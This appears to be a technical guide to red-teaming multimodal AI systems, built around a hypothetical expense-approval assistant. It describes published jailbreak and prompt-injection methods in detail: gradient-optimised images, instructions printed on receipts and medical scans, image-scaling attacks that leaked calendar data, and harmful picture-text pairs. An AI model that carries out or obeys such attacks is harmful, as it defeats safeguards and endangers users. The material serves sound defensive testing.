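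The researchers tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on puzzles that were certain to have a solution. To build each puzzle, they took text that nearly always leads to the same next word, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They then tried huge numbers of short openings in front of it until one made GPT-2, a small and older model, continue with something else. About one opening in a million did. Each attack then had to find any opening with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6 and 9.5 per cent. Because both attacks missed most of the puzzles known to be solvable, their failure to break a chat model does not show that the model is safe.

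The same researchers then used PGD on images. They started from random noise and changed the pixels for up to 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. This worked every time on all four open systems: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. LLaVA and Mini GPT-4 both build on Vicuna, the model that had mostly resisted the text attacks. The image attacks succeeded because pixel values can be adjusted in small steps, not because the language model had become much worse at refusing.

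This result is dated, and the test favored the attacker. The systems were small by present standards, and the researchers had all the gradients and set no real limit on how much they could change the input, although small changes turned out to be enough. They counted an attack as successful if the toxic word appeared anywhere in the answer. When they read some of the text-attack answers, they found a few in which Vicuna swore and then took it back. Even so, the older methods worked better once the systems accepted a second kind of input, which is strong evidence against the idea that they stop working in such systems.

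A tester can calculate gradients through a whole route only if every step in it is smooth. In the expense assistant's phone app, a photograph goes through resizing and the image encoder to the language model, so the tester can calculate gradients all the way if the company has the weights. In the part of the e-mail route that uses text recognition, the picture becomes a string of characters before it reaches the language model, and the gradient stops there. The tester can still use PGD against the text recogniser alone, to make it misread a digit.

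A gradient-based attack also needs a target output. Researchers usually choose the first few words of the answer they want, because a model that begins by complying often continues. Carlini and colleagues used this shortcut in 2023, but producing those words is only a substitute for the attack's real goal. A model may begin "Sure, I can approve that" and then send the claim to finance instead of approving it.

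### One input, one query and one fixed model

A robustness library normally changes one input and holds the others fixed. The method extends fairly easily to several inputs, since a tester can calculate gradients for a photograph and a voice note and change both. Deciding how much change to allow is harder, because there is no standard way to compare 8 steps of brightness with a certain amount of added sound, let alone with three extra words in an e-mail. Two teams could choose different but reasonable limits for each input and reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

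Holding everything else fixed is also unrealistic. The expense assistant's prompt contains policy text and notes on earlier claims, which the employee never sees and which change from claim to claim. A tester who optimises an altered receipt against one prompt may find a change that works only with that prompt. It is better to optimise over a sample of likely prompts and measure success on prompts outside that sample.

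The tools are also designed for models that return a single decision for each altered picture, and the same decision every time. Many products choose the next word partly at random, so the same altered receipt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The tester then has to submit each altered file many times and report how often it worked. Conversations are even harder to test, because the attacker can spread an attack over several messages and react to each reply. Rando and colleagues add that when an agent calls one tool after another, researchers often cannot see the intermediate results, which makes it difficult to improve a failed attempt.

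The sixth assumption is that the model stays the same. This holds for weights stored on the tester's own disk, but it often fails for models behind a commercial interface, because their owners update them without notice, sometimes in response to a newly published attack. Two tests run a month apart may therefore measure different systems. A company can reduce this problem by running its clean and altered files on the same day and by rerunning a few old attacks to check for unannounced changes.

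Each of the six assumptions can therefore hold for one route and fail for another. Nearly all hold for the photographed receipt if the company runs an open model with random sampling turned off. Almost none hold for a typed jailbreak against a closed chatbot, even though it involves only one kind of input. The type of answer, and how much of the system the tester can see and keep fixed, matter more than whether the test involves one kind of data or several, so IBM draws its dividing line in the wrong place.

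Rando and colleagues also raise objections to their own pessimism. One is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem, and the field has finally turned to real attackers. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than preventing misclassification, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every input right. They answer that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless questions, so it is hard to check even whether a model avoids a forbidden output. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They largely accept this for average attacks but doubt it for the worst ones.

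The first objection is a good one, and a company that pays out money cannot limit its tests to problems with neat definitions. But the advice from Rando and colleagues is useful on either view. They recommend picking out narrower problems that researchers can define and measure properly. One such problem is whether the assistant reads the total correctly after any change within a set limit, and a company can track the answer from one version to the next.

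### A gradient attack on a model that reads a traffic light

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a demonstration from January 2026, shows that the old method needs little change. A tester gives PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google, a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The model answers "stop". The attacker can alter only the picture.

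PaliGemma 2 could produce any word it knows, so the demonstration first turns it back into a classifier. Before each word, the model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit, and with random choices switched off it picks the highest. The loss is the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "go". PGD then changes the pixels to make this difference as small as possible. NVIDIA reports these values over 20 steps:

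| Step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 |

A difference in logits determines a ratio of probabilities. At step 4 the model is still about 3.7 times as likely to answer "stop" as "go". By step 8 the answer has changed to "go", and at step 20 "go" is about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". Most of this change comes from a drop in the logit for "stop", since the logit for "go" rises by less than 2.

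The researchers then used the same attack to make the model answer "eject". A two-label classifier could not have given this answer, and the developers of a car's software may not have planned for it. Tests of a vision-language model should therefore include answers that make no sense in context, to see how the program that receives them responds.

The attacker in this demonstration has the model's weights and the exact question, and can change every pixel. NVIDIA also simulated a sticker by optimising only the pixels of a white square within the picture. It considers such patches unlikely to work as real stickers, because their success depends heavily on position, lighting and camera noise. A known remedy is to randomly move, rotate and brighten the patch during the search, so that the result works under many conditions. One picture of a traffic light is evidence that the method carries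 over, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the method would work on a product.

A tester can set up the receipt attack in the same way. Everything before the first digit of the total stays the same, and the loss compares the logit for the correct digit with the logit for the wrong one. For answers of several tokens, Carlini and colleagues (2023) summed the losses for each token, calculating each loss as if the model had already produced the earlier tokens. The tester then has to save the altered receipt as an ordinary image file and submit it through the phone app, because rounding, compression and a twelvefold reduction in size can erase changes of a few brightness steps. If the attack works on the model but not through the app, the tester should include the app's resizing in the gradient calculation and try again before reporting that the product is safe.

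### Adapting the attack to the defence

Adding the resizing step is a small example of an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Researchers in the older field learned to insist on such attacks after years of publishing defences, most of which others quickly broke. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call a defence evaluation without adaptive attacks fundamentally flawed. Existing attacks with their standard settings are not enough, because their developers tuned them against earlier defences.

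When a PGD test overstates robustness, the usual cause is gradient masking. Some defences make the gradients useless, for example by making them very small or very noisy, so PGD fails to find damaging inputs that still exist. An attacker can often find these inputs by estimating gradients from the model's outputs or by using a different loss. A warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same model, since the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

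The guide also says that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a small secret, such as a random number, if the company can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out from the answers. If the expense company secretly blurs every photograph before the model reads it, employees will eventually learn about the blur, so the tester should design the attack to account for it.

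Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that developers working on language models had largely forgotten this lesson. They were testing their defences with fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or with general-purpose attacks on a small computing budget. The researchers adapted their own attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

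All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best ones to propose better inputs. Gradients were only one way to guide this loop, and the researchers still consider them unreliable for text. They generally recommend reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores how to write better attacks, or a search that keeps rewording the most successful attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The results support the conjecture Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made in 2023 that stronger text attacks would break models which had resisted weak ones. Gradients are no longer central to text attacks, but the practice of adapting the attack to the defence still fully applies.

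Nasr and colleagues obtained these figures by deliberately giving their attacker a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. They tested each defence alone, while a product may combine several and limit the number of attempts. They also used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking them by the results. But the people in the expense assistant's threat table have money to gain, and the company can set and test a limit on attempts. A fair report would state the attacker's budget and what the attacker knew about the defence. If the tester used only a fixed list of attacks, the report should describe the result as a minimum.

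### When the attack code is the weak part

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of its implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. The implementations came from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and from the original researchers' code.

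They scored each implementation on what they call optimality. For each picture, they treated the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks as the best possible. They then plotted how quickly accuracy falls as the limit on the change grows, both for the attack being scored and for a combined attack made up of these best results. The score compares the two curves. An attack that always finds the smallest change scores 100 per cent, and one that never succeeds within the relevant range scores zero.

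For one attack, an automatic version of PGD named APGD, the original code scored 90.9 per cent on a set of small images and ART's version scored 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to one setting, the number of starting points for the search. ART uses five random starting points and the original uses one, so ART's version used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller changes. The comparison is slightly unfair to ART, because a tester with no such cap might benefit from the extra restarts. It still shows that an unchecked default can make a model appear far more robust than it is.

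An attack's original code can perform worse than another library's version. On larger images, with a limit on how much any single pixel value could change, the original APGD scored 39.1 per cent, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97 per cent. The two versions used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, some of which made attacks crash.

ART's version of APGD shows that a success rate alone can hide a weak attack. With no limit on the size of the change, it fooled the classifiers on 98.8 per cent of the pictures, but it made much larger changes than necessary. Foolbox's version of another attack was more obviously faulty, because it succeeded on only 38 to 43 per cent of the small pictures, depending on how the researchers measured size, even with no limit on the change. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed,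 so the failures must come from the attack.

Testers can use the same check with little extra work. Before attacking the expense assistant, they can run the attack with a very large limit and confirm that it succeeds almost every time, then run it on an undefended model that others have already broken. They can also use two implementations and keep the more damaging result for each receipt. No single attack in AttackBench reached 100 per cent, so a combination will usually find more than the best one alone. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, so its ranking of attacks may not hold for vision-language models.

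### Auto-ART and the attempt to repair the tools

Auto-ART, the open-source framework in Talluri's 2026 preprint, is designed to apply these lessons. It checks for gradient masking before it runs any compute-heavy attack, and it measures the size of a change in several ways instead of one. Talluri tested it on ten image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

The classifiers were trained against attacks that limit how much any single input number can change. When Talluri also used other measures of the size of a change, average robust accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points. Under each model's worst measure, it fell by 23.5 points. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but the results section puts that gap at 11.2 points. The size of the drop also depends on the limit Talluri chose for each measure. The more reliable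 finding is that a model that resists one kind of small change can be much weaker against another, which a single score doesn't show.

The check for gradient masking looks less reliable. Talluri reports that it caught 92 per cent of 12 cases with known gradient masking, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases, so the figure does not predict how well the check would work on new models. The check also relies mainly on the average gradient being above a certain size, so a defence that hides its weaknesses by flattening the gradients would score low and could be missed. Auto-ART partly addresses this by also comparing white-box with black-box results.

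Auto-ART also has a quick screen that runs about 30 times as fast as AutoAttack and ranks the ten classifiers in a similar order. The screen measures how far apart the model keeps its classes internally, so it again assumes fixed labels, which a system that writes free text doesn't have. Auto-ART includes modules for language models and agents, but Talluri measured robustness only on classifiers of small pictures. For the receipt photographs, a tester could reasonably borrow the practice of reporting the worst result over several kinds of change. There is no comparable evidence yet that Auto-ART finds weaknesses in a system like the expense assistant.

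## Building tests for cross-modal attacks

Tests for cross-modal attacks need comparisons, because a success rate for photographs alone doesn't show why an attack worked or failed. If a malicious instruction on a photographed invoice has no effect, the model may have resisted it or failed to read it. If the instruction works, it might have worked just as well typed into the chat box, in which case the weakness has little to do with images. The right comparisons depend on how the attack crosses from one modality to another. An attacker can write or speak an instruction openly, compute a pattern that steers the encoder, split a harmful request between two inputs, or submit an image that changes before it reaches the model.

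### Instructions written in a picture or spoken in a recording

An attacker can put the words in a picture without special software and needs no access beyond the ability to submit a file. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) used this method for jailbreaks in *FigStep*. They had GPT-4 write 500 questions that break common usage policies, reworded each one as the heading of a list, and printed the heading above empty numbered items. They submitted each picture with a harmless typed request to fill in the list. They tried each picture five times on six open vision-language models and counted a success if human reviewers found prohibited content in any of the five answers. On average, the plain typed questions succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time and the pictures 82.5 per cent.

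The average covers very different cases. For a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, which had strict safety training, the rate rose from 23.8 to 82.6 per cent, so the training on text did little to protect the model against pictures. For a version built on an early Vicuna model, it rose only from 83.4 to 85.2 per cent, because there was little safety training to bypass. The largest rise was for CogVLM, from 8.2 to 87 per cent, but CogVLM looked safe on text because it often misunderstood questions that came without a picture and replied that the image didn't mention the subject.

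Gong and colleagues also checked whether the new wording, and not the picture, explained the rise. On 50 of the questions, they typed out everything in the attack, including the list:

| Model | Plain question, typed | Full attack wording, typed | List sent as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 18% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 0% | 82% |

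For LLaVA-1.5, the new wording accounts for 28 points of the 60-point rise, and moving the list into a picture accounts for the other 32. A tester who compared only the first and last columns would attribute all 60 points to the picture. Results also depend on the typed request that accompanies the picture. When the researchers printed the original question in the picture and asked the model to answer it, the rates were 0, 26 and 4 per cent. A tester who turns old text prompts into pictures and gets no successes may therefore have found only that this typed request doesn't work.

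The same method works for prompt injection, where the victim is the user. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial models medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer and asked for a description. They added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either typed into the prompt, printed on the image or printed on another image sent just before. They ran each version three times, for a total of 594 attacks.

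Clusmann and colleagues also measured how often each model missed the cancer on unaltered images. GPT-4o missed 22 per cent without the attack and 89 per cent with it, while Reka's model, Reka Core, missed 41 and 92 per cent. The two models' miss rates under attack are similar, but the attack changed GPT-4o's answers more often, because Reka Core already missed many of the tumours without it. The study therefore uses the rise in the miss rate as the attack success rate, which is 67 per cent for GPT-4o and 51 per cent for Reka Core. In *FigStep*, the same term means the share of questions that succeeded at least once in five tries, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

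The researchers tested only models that could name the organ in at least half of the images. This is a sensible check that a model can interpret medical images, but it doesn't show that the model can read small or faint print. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 per cent of the tumours when the text was clear and 14 per cent when it was faint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58 per cent with clear text and 33 per cent with faint text. The Claude models may have ignored the faint instruction or may not have seen it, and the experiment can't show which. Asking each model to copy out the printed words would have helped. The study also had no images of healthy patients, so a model that reported cancer in every image would have got a perfect score.

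For the expense assistant, the tester can print an instruction on a receipt in several sizes and contrasts and submit each version by e-mail. For voice notes, the tester can generate the instruction as speech and mix it under an employee's voice at several volumes. In a separate run, the tester asks the assistant to repeat everything it hears. Less work has been published on audio than on images, so the tester has less to compare the audio results with.

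### Changes that steer the encoder

A picture can also carry an attack without containing any readable words. The attacker uses gradients to make small changes to the pixels until the encoder's output pushes the language model towards a chosen behaviour. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Image Hijacks*, with white-box access to a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. One picture made the model print a link to a malicious site, and another made it copy the user's request into an e-mail command. They optimised these two over thousands of unrelated user requests so that the pictures would work whatever the user typed. They optimised a third picture over a set of harmful requests so that the model would comply with similar ones.

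When each colour value could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, the malicious link never appeared. With a limit of 4, it appeared in the answers to 94 per cent of 1,000 new requests, and with a limit of 32, it appeared in all of them. A tester who tried only a limit of 2 would have reported a safe model. With the unaltered picture, the link never appeared but 4 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded, so the tester has to compare any jailbreak rate with that figure.

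Loosening the limit did not always help the attacker. The jailbreak rate was 92 per cent with a limit of 8 but only 64 per cent with no limit. Bailey and colleagues think the search optimised too strongly for its substitute goal of making the model begin its answer with words of agreement. The model produced those words but then didn't answer the question. The researchers noticed this because they judged the final answers by hand. An automatic check of the opening words would have counted many of those failures as successes.

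*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes an attack that requires access only to the image encoder, not the language model. The attacker picks a target, such as a picture of something forbidden, and records the encoder's output for it. The attacker then alters a harmless-looking picture until the encoder's output for it is close to the target's, and sends the altered picture with a generic question. This is a realistic threat because many products reuse published encoders.

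Gong and colleagues tried a version of this attack on MiniGPT-4, using 150 questions that it never answered when asked directly. The attack succeeded on 20 to 32 per cent of them, depending on the topic, while their own printed lists succeeded on 38 to 86 per cent. Because they were comparing a rival method with their own, the results may somewhat favour theirs. Still, printed lists are the cruder attack and may well be the more dangerous, so a tester with little time should start with printed words.

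Before judging the language model, a tester who has the encoder can measure how close the encoder's output for the altered picture is to its output for the target. If the output has barely moved towards the target, the attack failed at its first step, and the result doesn't show whether the language model would have resisted. The tester should repeat the measurement on the file as the product receives it, after resizing and compression. These steps don't always remove the attack. Bailey and colleagues found that square patches optimised to work anywhere in the picture survived heavy compression, although they weren't designed to.

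### Whether optimised pictures transfer to unseen models

Most testers of commercial products don't have the weights of the language model or the encoder, so they have to rely on images optimised against open models. Researchers disagree about how often these images transfer to commercial products.

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported strong transfer to four open models. Bailey and colleagues had found none when they moved pictures between LLaVA and BLIP-2, with a success rate of 0 per cent in both directions. A picture they optimised against two models at once worked on both, with success rates of 99.8 and 80.6 per cent, but still scored 0 on a third.

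*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) is the largest study of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues used more than 40 open models, optimising images against single models and groups of eight. Every image worked on the models it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other model. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with a model the image was optimised against made no difference.

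The exceptions were near-copies with identical starting weights and overlapping training data. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the models' answers were. The score was about 87.5 per cent on the attacked model, and on its close relatives it rose from about 15 to between 40 and 60 per cent. Attacking eight close relatives together gave nearly the highest possible score on most of the remaining ones. But the attack did not transfer if the developers had trained the connection between encoder and language model in two stages instead of one. The researchers don't claim that transfer is impossible. They suggest that a picture has so many pixels to adjust that the search finds a solution peculiar to one model, and that restricting the search might help attacks transfer.

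In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the search for a jailbreak image by randomly moving, turning and resizing the picture and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded answers with roughly the right meaning instead of requiring exact words. The resulting picture contained shapes that resemble letters. They optimised it against one open model, Qwen2-VL, and it also worked on several others.

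The attack includes a typed template that tells the model how to begin its answer, so the researchers also tried the template without the picture. These are their success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for models they had not optimised against:

| Model | No attack | Template, no picture | Template and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
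| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The picture clearly matters for three of the models. For LLaVA-1.6, the template accounts for almost all of the effect, and a tester who left out the middle column would have reported very strong transfer when the result was mostly a text jailbreak.

On three commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average rate rose from 20 per cent with no attack to 32 per cent with the attack. All three models are small, and Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test. They also give no figures for the template alone on these models, so we can't tell how much the picture contributed. Its effect could be smaller than the 12-point rise, or larger if the template alone lowered the rate, as it did for GLM-4.1V on another set of questions, from 46 to under 8 per cent.

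The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When Cui and colleagues tested an older optimised picture on the same models, it averaged 41.5 per cent on one set of questions, against 40.6 per cent with no attack. This supports what Schaeffer and colleagues found for ordinary methods. The newer method, which restricts the search, can produce a picture that transfers between fairly small open models, but the evidence for transfer to the strongest closed models is much weaker.

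The tester should also consider the attacker's goal. Bailey and colleagues hid instructions in pictures, but they point out that the attacks known to transfer to closed systems instead made models misread what a picture showed. For example, altered images made Google's Bard give wrong descriptions. If the expense company uses a closed model, its tester should therefore first try to transfer pictures that make the model misread an amount, then pictures that hide an instruction to approve the expense. For either attack, the tester should also submit the same text with the unaltered picture and with no picture. If nothing transfers, the report should name the open models used, because one more similar to the product's model might have given a different result.

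### Harm split between two inputs

A joint-modal attack combines a picture and text that are each harmless alone but harmful together. These pairs are hard to write by hand, so *CrossGuard* (Zhang, Li and Lu, 2025) automated the process. The researchers started with harmful written requests and matched each with a harmless photograph related to one of its words. They then trained a language model to rewrite the request, rewarding it for text that a safety filter rated safe, that kept the original meaning when combined with the photograph, and that repeated little of what the photograph showed. The method doesn't use the target model's answers, so the attacker only needs to be able to submit the finished pair.

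The comparison is good because the harmful requests in the baseline also came with pictures. Against GPT-4o, the original requests succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time and the rewritten pairs 70.4 per cent. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 9 and 44.4 per cent. The rewriting is the weak point, because software judged whether each pair kept its meaning, and a pair can differ so much from the original request that a helpful answer does no harm. A tester who generates pairs this way should have a person read a sample and should judge every answer against the original goal.

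These attacks need their own test because a system can be good at refusing instructions printed in an image and still miss the harm in a combination of two harmless pieces. In the same study, the *FigStep* pictures succeeded against GPT-4o 1.6 per cent of the time, while 167 handmade joint-modal pairs succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a filter that examines the picture and text together. Attacks using the handmade pairs succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time when they trained the filter without their generated examples, and 5.4 per cent when they included them. This is encouraging, but the tests used fixed collections of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the filter might do better.

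For the expense assistant, the tester can build a small set of claims around each forbidden combination. Suppose an employee photographs a hotel bill for the night of 3 March and, in a voice note, claims mileage for driving home that same evening. The assistant could properly pay either claim alone, but together they suggest that nobody used the room. The tester submits this pair, then the same bill with a note about driving home the next morning, then the original note with a bill for the night before. The assistant should send only the original pair to finance. If it pays all three, it isn't combining the inputs. If it refers all three, it is flagging hotel bills whether or not they conflict with the note, and a test containing only the forbidden pair would miss that fault.

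### Pictures that change on their way to the model

In the attacks so far, the model and a human reviewer see roughly the same picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a hostile instruction once the product shrinks them.

This is possible because some methods of shrinking a picture discard most of its pixels. When the photograph is shrunk from 4,032 pixels wide to 336, each new pixel replaces a block of 12 by 12, or 144, old ones. The nearest-neighbour method keeps only one pixel from each block. An attacker who changes only those pixels, 0.7 per cent of the photograph, controls the entire small picture. If the software instead averaged all 144, turning one of them from black to white would brighten the new pixel by less than 2 steps out of 255.

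Bicubic interpolation, a common method for resizing images, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits used a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the heavily weighted pixels there. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red, which made black letters visible.

The attacker needs to know how the product shrinks pictures, but doesn't need the model's weights. Trail of Bits identified the shrinking method by uploading test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, because each method leaves its own blur and distortion. The company then demonstrated the attack on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark. In one case, a harmless-looking picture caused an agent to send a user's calendar data to the attacker, partly because a setting automatically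 approved every tool call. Trail of Bits reported no success rates, so its work shows that the attack was possible on these products in 2025, but not how reliable it was or whether it still works.

A tester with access to the product's software can check for this directly by saving the picture the model receives, running text recognition on it and on the original upload, and looking for words that appear only in the smaller version. The tester also submits the small picture itself to see whether the model obeys those words. If the attack works with the small picture but not the large one, the tester has probably misidentified the shrinking method, and the product is still vulnerable to someone who identifies it correctly.

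Trail of Bits advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems hardest to attack. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. For the expense assistant, finance staff who review a suspicious claim should see the shrunken picture as well as the original. Other processing steps can create similar gaps between the original and what the model receives. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) lists changes to audio and the reduction of a picture's colours as other possible routes. A voice note that passes through noise removal before transcription would be an obvious case to test.

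### One goal in several versions

Each of these experiments depended on a comparison, and a tester can build the comparisons in from the start. The unit of the test is a goal, such as "the payment system approves a claim that the policy sends to finance". The tester prepares several versions of each goal:

| Version | What the tester submits | What the result tells the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The receipt without an attack | How often the system makes the same mistake anyway |
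| Plain text | The goal as a typed request | Whether the attack needs a picture at all |
| Same words, typed | All the wording of the picture attack, as text | How much of the effect comes from the wording |
| Picture | The receipt with the printed instruction | The success rate of the attack |
| Perception control | The same receipt with a harmless sentence in place of the instruction, and a request to copy it out | Whether the model could read the print |
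| Look-alike | A receipt with a similar layout and similar but legitimate wording | How often the system blocks honest claims |

Every version of an attack should reach the system through the same channel. If the tester types the text version into the chat box but e-mails the image version, the two are subject to different filters and permissions as well as differing in modality. For an e-mail attack, the tester should therefore put the text version in the body of an e-mail.

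The perception control uses a harmless sentence because a model may refuse to copy out a hostile one. If it did, the tester would record the refusal as a failure to read and exclude a picture the model had handled well, making the attack look more successful than it was. The harmless sentence should match the hostile one in length, font, contrast and position. The tester should also run this control in a separate conversation, because asking a model to read small print draws its attention to that text.

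Tests need look-alikes because a system can get a perfect attack score by refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues found that two existing filters, JailDAM and HiddenDetect, blocked most attacks in one test but also a large share of ordinary harmless questions. Look-alikes are a harder test than ordinary questions. For the expense assistant, one might be a genuine invoice that says "approved by the project manager, please pay promptly". Suppose the company receives 1,000 claims a week, 2 of them hostile, and the system wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the honest ones. Staff would then have to sort out about 50 honest claims a week to stop 2 attacks, and they might soon start approving blocked claims without looking.

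Many models give different answers to the same input, so the tester should run each version several times. *FigStep* reports that one attempt per question succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on MiniGPT-4, while ten attempts succeeded at least once on 98 per cent of the questions. The tester should choose the number of runs and the rule for combining them in advance, and use the same ones for text and pictures. Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 per cent of runs in either form. If the tester runs the text once and the picture five times, and counts the picture as a success if any run succeeds, the expected rates are 3 and 14 per cent, even though the two forms are equally effective.

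### A worked example

Suppose the tester has 200 goals and tries each as typed text and as print in a picture, with the same number of runs and the same rule for success. The results are:

| | Picture succeeds | Picture fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text succeeds | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Text fails | 18 | 176 | 194 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The success rate is 3 per cent for text and 11 per cent for pictures. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can use McNemar's test, which is meant for pairs of yes-or-no results. The 4 goals that succeeded both ways and the 176 that failed both ways say nothing about which form works better, so the test sets them aside. That leaves 20 goals where the results differed, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the form made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour text or pictures, like the toss of a coin.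 The exact test asks how often 20 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 2 to 18, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0004.

C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 goals. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000, so the tester can be fairly confident that the picture version works better on goals like these. The calculation assumes that the goals are independent, so the tester should count all rewordings of a request as one goal. If the 18 successes were rewordings of only three requests, the evidence would be much weaker. The test also doesn't show why the picture version worked better. If its wording differed from the typed version, the tester has to repeat the comparison with the same words typed.

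Suppose the perception control shows that the model could read the print in only 170 of the pictures, and that all the successes, for both text and pictures, were among those 170 goals. The picture rate becomes 22 out of 170, or 12.9 per cent, and the text rate on the same goals is 3.5 per cent. The p-value stays the same because the 20 discordant pairs haven't changed. Both picture rates are worth reporting, because the 11 per cent measures how often the attacks succeed against the product today with this set of pictures, and the 12.9 per cent how often they succeed when the model can read the instruction.

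The correction is small here because the model could read most of the pictures. Suppose the company also tests a cheaper model, and only 5 of the 200 pictures succeed. Its rate of 2.5 per cent looks much better than 11 per cent, and without a perception control the company might buy it for its safety. But if the cheaper model could read only 40 of the pictures, including the 5 that succeeded, its rate on legible pictures is 12.5 per cent, about the same as the first model's. It appears safer because it can't read most of the pictures, and an attacker can get around that by printing the instruction in larger type. An update that helps the assistant read faded receipts could also accidentally make it more vulnerable. If a model can't read any of the pictures, its success rate will be zero, and the tester should record the attack as untested.

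## Choosing a red-teaming tool and reading multimodal results

With 200 goals, six versions of each and five runs per version, a tester has 6,000 submissions to send and judge. Red-teaming tools automate most of this work, but they differ in where their attacks come from and what they count as a success. Researchers have also used automated attacks to test whether pictures and speech make a system easier to attack, with conflicting results.

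### How five tools make and judge attacks

garak is an open-source scanner for language models. It runs a battery of probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at one weakness, and detectors then check the answers for signs of success. Most of the prompts are fixed, so a company can run the same battery after every update and look for changes. A good score is weak evidence about a determined attacker, who can read the same public prompts and reword the ones that fail. The detectors also make errors, which can raise or lower the score.

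PyRIT, which Microsoft's AI Red Team released in February 2024, is a toolkit for building tests. The tester writes a short program that connects a target, an attack, a scorer and, if needed, converters that change the form of each prompt. The attack can send a fixed list of prompts or have another model read each reply and write the next message. Writing the program takes more work than starting a scan, but the tester can write a target that sends an e-mail and a scorer that reads the payment record.

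In Promptfoo, the tester describes the application in a configuration file, and a model writes attacks to suit that description. A test of the expense assistant might include requests for a colleague's hotel bills, which a general list would not. The attacks can differ each time the model writes them, so a tester who wants to compare two versions of a product has to save the first set and reuse it.

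OpenRT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a research framework that includes 37 published jailbreak methods, of which 26 are black-box text attacks, nine are black-box picture attacks and two need the model's weights. Some methods send a single prompt, while others have several attacking models cooperate over a long conversation. The tester can choose the evaluator, either a rule that looks for refusal phrases or a model that scores each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

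The published outline of the OpenRT program counts an attack as unsuccessful if it stops with a software error. If 50 of 200 attempts crash and 30 of the other 150 succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15 per cent, although it was 20 per cent among the attempts that ran without crashing. Testers should check how OpenRT handles errors before trusting a low score, and should count errors separately.

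*MUSE* (2026) presents a browser-based testing platform with three multi-turn attacks: Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates; PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its request after each failure; and Violent Durian. The platform can send each message as text, an image, audio or video. It saves each run as a single record of the settings and every message, file, reply and verdict, so another person can later check why an attempt counted as a success.

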